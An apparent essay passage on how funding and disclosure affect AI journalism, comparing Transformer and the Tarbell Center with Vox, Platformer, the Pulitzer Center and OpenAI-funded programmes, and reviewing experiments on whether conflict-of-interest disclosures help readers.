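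Vox's Future Perfect is the closest precedent for Transformer. One of its first writers announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, as a section that would approach the world "from an effective altruist perspective". In *Future Perfect*, a talk on the section's first year, Piper recalled hearing that the Rockefeller Foundation had given Vox a grant for the project. Open Philanthropy had not funded it by the end of 2024. Future Perfect therefore shared effective altruism's outlook without depending on the movement's largest funder, whereas Transformer's outlook and funding come from largely the same source. Celia Ford was a Future Perfect fellow before she became a reporter at Transformer.

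Vox has since taken money to cover other subjects. Its *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026) permit philanthropic grants and say the grants do not affect its editorial independence. In December 2025 it announced a section on economic growth that Arnold's foundation pays for entirely. Radio Free's *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded 'Abundance' vertical aligns with Silicon Valley's political priorities* (2025) argued that Arnold, who made his fortune trading energy, and other AI enthusiasts have their own reasons to want energy projects built faster. As with PBS, one donor was paying for coverage of a subject in which he had an interest.

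Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, discloses a personal tie to Anthropic, where his fiancé is a software engineer. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton explains that they live together and share household expenses, that he will not use his fiancé as a source, and that the fiancé's work is outside his main areas of coverage. Every edition links to the policy, and new subscribers also get the link by email.

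Newton also promises a notice at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. He opened one Platformer column, on how AI was changing newsletters, by telling readers in two short sentences that it touched on AI and that his fiancé worked at Anthropic.

Transformer would bar a reporter with the same relationship from covering Anthropic directly. That rule is safer, but a newsletter that depends on one main writer would struggle to follow it without ignoring one of the most important companies on its beat. Newton's notice applies to more articles than many funder disclosures do. If Transformer disclosed its funding the same way, it would name Coefficient Giving at the top of every article about AI risk.

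### Other funders of AI reporting

Like the Tarbell Center, the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit, funds AI journalism from a declared point of view. It introduced nine fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), where it accused large technology companies of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives" and said it wanted reporting on AI's real and current effects. The fellows, who work in countries including Jordan, Malawi, Indonesia and India, get up to $25,000 each over ten months to investigate data centres, surveillance and government use of AI models.

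For the first time, each fellow must also write and carry out an impact plan. From the start, fellows will ask who could use their findings, including policymakers, and how to reach them. The Tarbell Center told applicants that journalists can drive engagement with policy proposals, but this fellowship's funder makes planning for influence part of the job. The plan gives fellows a reason to hope for findings that somebody can act on, though it does not dictate what they will find. A report that a government's algorithm works well would be harder to build a campaign around.

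Anyone who objects to the Tarbell Center because it chooses reporters to suit a view of AI should object to the Pulitzer Center on the same grounds. The main difference is how many funders each depends on. The Pulitzer Center names six organisations behind its AI network, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations and Omidyar Network, the Anthropic shareholder whose payment to Jasmine Sun drew criticism. The announcement does not list how much each gave, so one of them could still dominate.

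Its grants can also make the original funders harder to identify. The Associated Press (AP) tells readers that the Pulitzer Center paid for *Tracked*, its series on AI in everyday life, but AP's funding page does not name the foundations that fund the Pulitzer Center, so readers would have to visit a second site to find them.

OpenAI funds journalism on a comparable scale. It first supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms, in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reported a further $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for OpenAI's technology over two years. *OpenAI adds $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a partly AI-drafted account based on Nieman Lab's reporting, described a new $10 million commitment to the Lenfest Institute, half in cash and half in credits. The institute's programme has placed AI engineers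 in 11 American news organisations. Together, the two new commitments include $10 million in cash, the same amount the Tarbell Center plans to give out by the end of 2027.

OpenAI's money mostly pays for tools and the people who build them, so it has less influence than the Tarbell Center's over who reports on AI. But the conflict is more direct, because OpenAI is constantly in AI news and Coefficient Giving seldom is. Newsrooms that build their archives and search tools on OpenAI's credits may also find those credits expensive to replace. The technology chief of The Philadelphia Inquirer told Nieman Lab that he would much rather spend the credits than the paper's own money.

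Axios, which also takes OpenAI's money, ended its article with a note that OpenAI helps pay for its local editions and has licensed part of its archive. NBC added this kind of disclosure to its story only after a complaint.

### An outlet that disclosed nothing

Readers can find the ties described so far, sometimes with effort. The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in December 2025, had no masthead, bylines or named editors. Johnston (2026) investigated the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* after Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded a suspicious interview request from a "Michael Chen", a reporter nobody could trace.

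Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which flagged 69% as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code also suggested that AI was writing articles. It contained a button for generating a draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site nonetheless described its work as independent reporting.

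It is less certain who was behind the site. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus, wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to it, and many of its articles suited the interests of Novus's clients. One client is the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's main backers. Johnston presented the link to the fund as an inference, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* cautioned that it was "not a smoking gun".

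Leading the Future then confirmed part of the connection. In a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, it said an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. OpenAI has denied funding or supporting the group. There is good evidence that one covert outlet was linked to pro-AI political money through a contractor, but not that OpenAI or Leading the Future ordered the articles.

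The site had little effect. Only about 15% of its articles concerned AI, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found that it had attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new since the exposé. Johnston is not neutral either, since he leads the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. One reader commented that his article would be better if he explained who he was and who funded his work.

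### How Transformer and the Tarbell Center compare

Transformer goes beyond common practice in stating its beliefs, refusing advertising and taking reporters with conflicts of interest off stories. It also discloses a funding tie when it interviews a funder's employee, which the Center for Public Integrity's rule did not clearly require. Like nearly every newsroom here, it promises that donors will not influence its reporting, but readers cannot check most of these promises.

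The Tarbell Center's threshold for naming donors, $10,000, is in the middle of the range. The threshold is $1,000 at the Texas Tribune, $5,000 at the institute, and $50,000 at Poynter, a journalism school and publisher in Florida. Where the names appear matters more than the threshold. The Tarbell Center could make story-level disclosure a condition of its fellowships and grants, and until it does, its practice will fall short of the one the Tribune returned to.

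The Tarbell Center's grants panel is another weak point. Creative Writing News, a site that lists opportunities for writers, wrongly describes the panel as independent. Its members include Hashim, who helps to lead the center, and Newton, whose video show later received Tarbell money. Both know the field well, and a panel of AI journalists will always have such ties.

The Tarbell Center differs most from other mission-driven newsrooms in how concentrated its funding is. Single-subject newsrooms generally rely more on foundations than other nonprofit newsrooms do, and the institute limits anonymous money but not how much may come from one named donor. Even so, the Tarbell Center gets about 89% of its recorded income from Coefficient Giving, which makes it far more dependent on one funder than ProPublica became. On Manifund's figures, it would have to raise roughly another $20 million from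 other donors, and nothing more from Coefficient Giving, to bring that share down to half.

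## Does disclosure help readers judge what they read?

People want different things from disclosure. A newsroom may hope it will raise readers' trust, while a reader may want to know about a funder in order to allow for any slant. Disclosure might also make reporters and funders behave better, because other people can see the tie. These aims can conflict if, for example, a note about Coefficient Giving leads someone to take a story on AI risk less seriously. The note may have served as a warning even though it failed to raise trust.

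### Trust

Early evidence suggested that openness might earn readers' trust. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) described a test by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas, with more than 1,200 people. Those who saw an article with a box explaining how the journalist had approached the story rated the news organisation as significantly more reliable.

The published experiments on these boxes were less encouraging. On a mock news site, a box made no difference to credibility among 753 people. A more prominent box raised credibility among about 600 readers of USA Today and The Tennessean, but a less prominent one made no difference among 321 readers of three other newspapers. The box apparently has to be hard to miss to have an effect, and a positive result in only one of three experiments is weak support for a policy.

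Other researchers did raise credibility by adding several kinds of information at once, about the author and about why and how the author wrote the story. Credibility rose on all three topics they tried, whatever the readers' politics. But *The more, the better?*, which reported two online experiments with 2,262 participants in total, found that transparency did not affect the credibility of the article or the newspaper. Readers' involvement and their general scepticism about the media mattered more. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, concluded from the first of two experiments that transparency in its current form may not increase trust.

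Such results may occur because readers don't notice the information. *Designing for Trust* tested this by tracking the eyes of 90 people as they read local news about suicide. Paying attention to a transparency box sometimes changed how ethical they thought the reporting was, but it did not significantly change how credible they found the outlet. With only 90 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

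Declaring a viewpoint may affect readers differently from explaining a method. Swedish researchers found in 2014 that explaining the journalist's stance on an issue had a positive effect. But other scholars count the same experiment as a case where transparency failed, so it is only slightly encouraging for Transformer.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notices about the use of AI in writing news and found that detailed ones lowered both trust and subscriptions, while a one-line notice did about as well as none. Participants checked sources least when they saw no notice, so disclosure may change what readers do even when it doesn't make them more trusting. By analogy, a single line naming the Tarbell Center might have little effect on a host newsroom's subscriptions or readers' trust in it, although readers could react differently to a note about funding.

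None of these results comes from a story about AI risk that named a philanthropic funder. A funder note is unlikely to raise trust more than a process box does, because it gives readers a possible reason for doubt rather than evidence of care.

### The coin-jar experiment

A reader who knows about a conflict of interest still has to work out how much difference it made. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test how well people do this. Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, describes the procedure in detail.

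The experimenters divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each, knowing that every jar held between $10 and $30. For each jar, the estimators received a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then guessed its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others earned more, up to $5.50, the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value. For half of the groups with this conflict of interest, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion showed the estimator how the adviser was paid. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, which let the experimenters measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

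| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
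| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that change was not statistically significant. Their errors grew significantly, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The average guess after disclosure was $18.14, which matched the jars' true average of $18.16 almost exactly, but only by accident. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average towards the truth, although individual guesses varied more. Estimators who sensibly discounted the advice therefore sometimes moved away from the right answer.

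A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided that problem. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they had to disclose it by hand. This time, estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but they still earned less than those who didn't know, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

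Part of the problem is that people struggle to ignore a number they have seen. In another test in Cain's thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read only that its source "may have been trying" to sway them, wording that imitated the vague notices common in finance. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A newsroom's standing list of funders is at least as vague about which way a particular story might lean.

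Loewenstein and colleagues reported that participants put less weight on conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each was labeled to show whether its source had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. News readers seldom get all three conditions at once. A second article also helps less if its experts share the first one's funder, the problem Muse raised.

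### How disclosure changes the person who discloses

The coin-jar advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, perhaps because they expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up described by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants did judge biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first.

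In another follow-up, most of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected estimators to see through obvious exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues also noted that when disclosure rules on health and safety have helped, they have tended to do so more by changing the behaviour of those who had to disclose than by changing that of the public. The equivalent in journalism would be an editor who turns down a grant because the funder's name would have to appear under the story.

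Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow biased advice. Participants chose between two rolls of a die, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of participants complied if the conflict was not disclosed and 81% complied if it was. Participants who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser. The effect shrank when they could choose in private or learned of the conflict from someone else. Someone reading an article alone faces little of this pressure, so the effect is a much bigger concern when doctors disclose conflicts than when newspapers do.

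Other real-world conditions might also help. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledged experiments in which feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure, but they were unconvinced because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the discloser was lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggested it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

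Paid advice resembles funded news in that the audience depends on someone who knows more and may have a reason to favor one side. But the incentives are much weaker in news. A coin-jar adviser earned more for each extra dollar of error, up to a limit, whereas a Tarbell fellow earns the same salary whether or not a story makes AI look dangerous. Fellows may hope for an extension or another grant, but they also answer to an editor, and knowledgeable sources can complain about mistakes.

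Moral licensing is a more plausible risk for an outlet than strategic exaggeration. Editors who have told readers that they cover AI "through that lens" could feel that readers have had fair warning, and look less hard for evidence against their own view. Nobody has shown that this happens at Transformer, and its right of reply gives it some protection.

Slant is harder for readers to detect when reporters sincerely believe what they write. If a funder supports reporters who already think AI could be catastrophic, the risk estimates they publish are the ones they hold privately. Readers looking for exaggeration would find none, and could miss a slant that comes from who was hired.

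### What funding changes when nobody interferes

In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2019) studied foundation funding of nonprofit international news. In 2017 they conducted 74 interviews with people at ten foundations, nine intermediaries that pass on foundation money, and 13 news outlets. The foundations generally did not try to influence content directly, and many took care to avoid doing so.

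The foundations' caution also affected coverage. They rarely advertised for applications because they did not want newsrooms to chase their priorities. Instead, foundation and newsroom staff met at conferences and talked until they found a subject both wanted to cover, which in one case took almost three years. The grant then paid for reporting on a broad theme such as global health. Editors could truthfully say they chose every story, but the foundation still got more reporting on its theme. Coverage concentrated on subjects such as human trafficking and international development, while human rights and press freedom attracted less support.

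Many foundations also wanted evidence of impact, which gave journalists a reason to think about the outcomes of their reporting as well as its findings. Outlets that disliked courting funders tended not to last. The editor of Humanosphere, a news site that closed in 2017, blamed the site's funding trouble partly on being a journalist without the temperament for sales.

Foundations had a practical reason to leave editors alone. Several interviewees explained that independent journalism is more credible and therefore more influential, so a genuine firewall can still serve the funder's purpose. Unlike these foundations, the Tarbell Center advertises its fellowships and publishes its grant priorities. This makes the process easier for outsiders to enter and inspect, but applicants also learn what to propose.

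Scott and colleagues did not analyse articles or follow newsrooms over time, so they can describe incentives better than they can measure changes in coverage. Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson reached a more troubling conclusion after interviewing more than 40 people at digital nonprofit outlets and their funders. They found that foundation money "is often premised on editorial influence" (Nieman Lab, 2020). Lincoln (2025) notes that scholars have done little research on journalism philanthropy, so it is hard to say which account is more typical.

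*Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023), the survey that found so few written disclosure policies at commercial newsrooms, also suggests that newsrooms quietly shift what they cover much more often than funders interfere. It included 156 funders as well as the newsrooms. Among the nonprofits, 92% said funders never saw stories before publication. But 19% said that, even without any explicit conversation, they had increased coverage of issues known to interest a funder, while only 1% said they had avoided an issue for a funder's sake.

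Coefficient Giving's position is also fairly common. In the same survey, 57% of funders had paid for journalism on subjects where they were trying to change policy or public behaviour, as had three-quarters of private foundations. Yet 64% of funders had no written rules about taking part in grantees' editorial decisions, and half had no specific policy on what grantees should disclose beyond what the law requires. Only about one in seven nonprofit newsrooms had a policy of refusing money from funders with such an interest in the subject.

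Disclosure was inconsistent even in the easiest case, when a newsroom reported on its own funder or partner. About 45% of the nonprofits had done so, and 71% of those said they had mentioned the tie in every story. The American Press Institute had found in 2015 that about two-thirds mentioned it, so practice had improved little. These figures are also self-reported. The report discloses that foundations that fund journalism helped pay for the survey, including Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of John Arnold, who also funded *Pension Peril*.

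### Reading a funded story about AI

If a story about a dangerous AI model discloses that the Tarbell Center paid the reporter's salary, the coin-jar results suggest that readers can't count on instinct to correct for any bias. They may hardly adjust, or they may adjust in the wrong direction. Anyone who dismissed NBC's story because of its late funding note would have ended up less informed, since OpenAI had sent subpoenas to its critics.

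A funding disclosure is useful mainly as a reason to check the story. Readers can open the paper or court filing behind it and look for another account by a reporter and experts who don't have the same funder. It also helps to look at what else the newsroom covers, because a funder's influence on the choice of subjects would not show up as an error in any one article.

Even a careful reader cannot know how much to discount a story. Cain and colleagues could measure bias exactly because they knew how much the coins were worth. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so an experiment on AI stories could show whether a funder note changed readers' beliefs about that risk, but not whether it made those beliefs more accurate.
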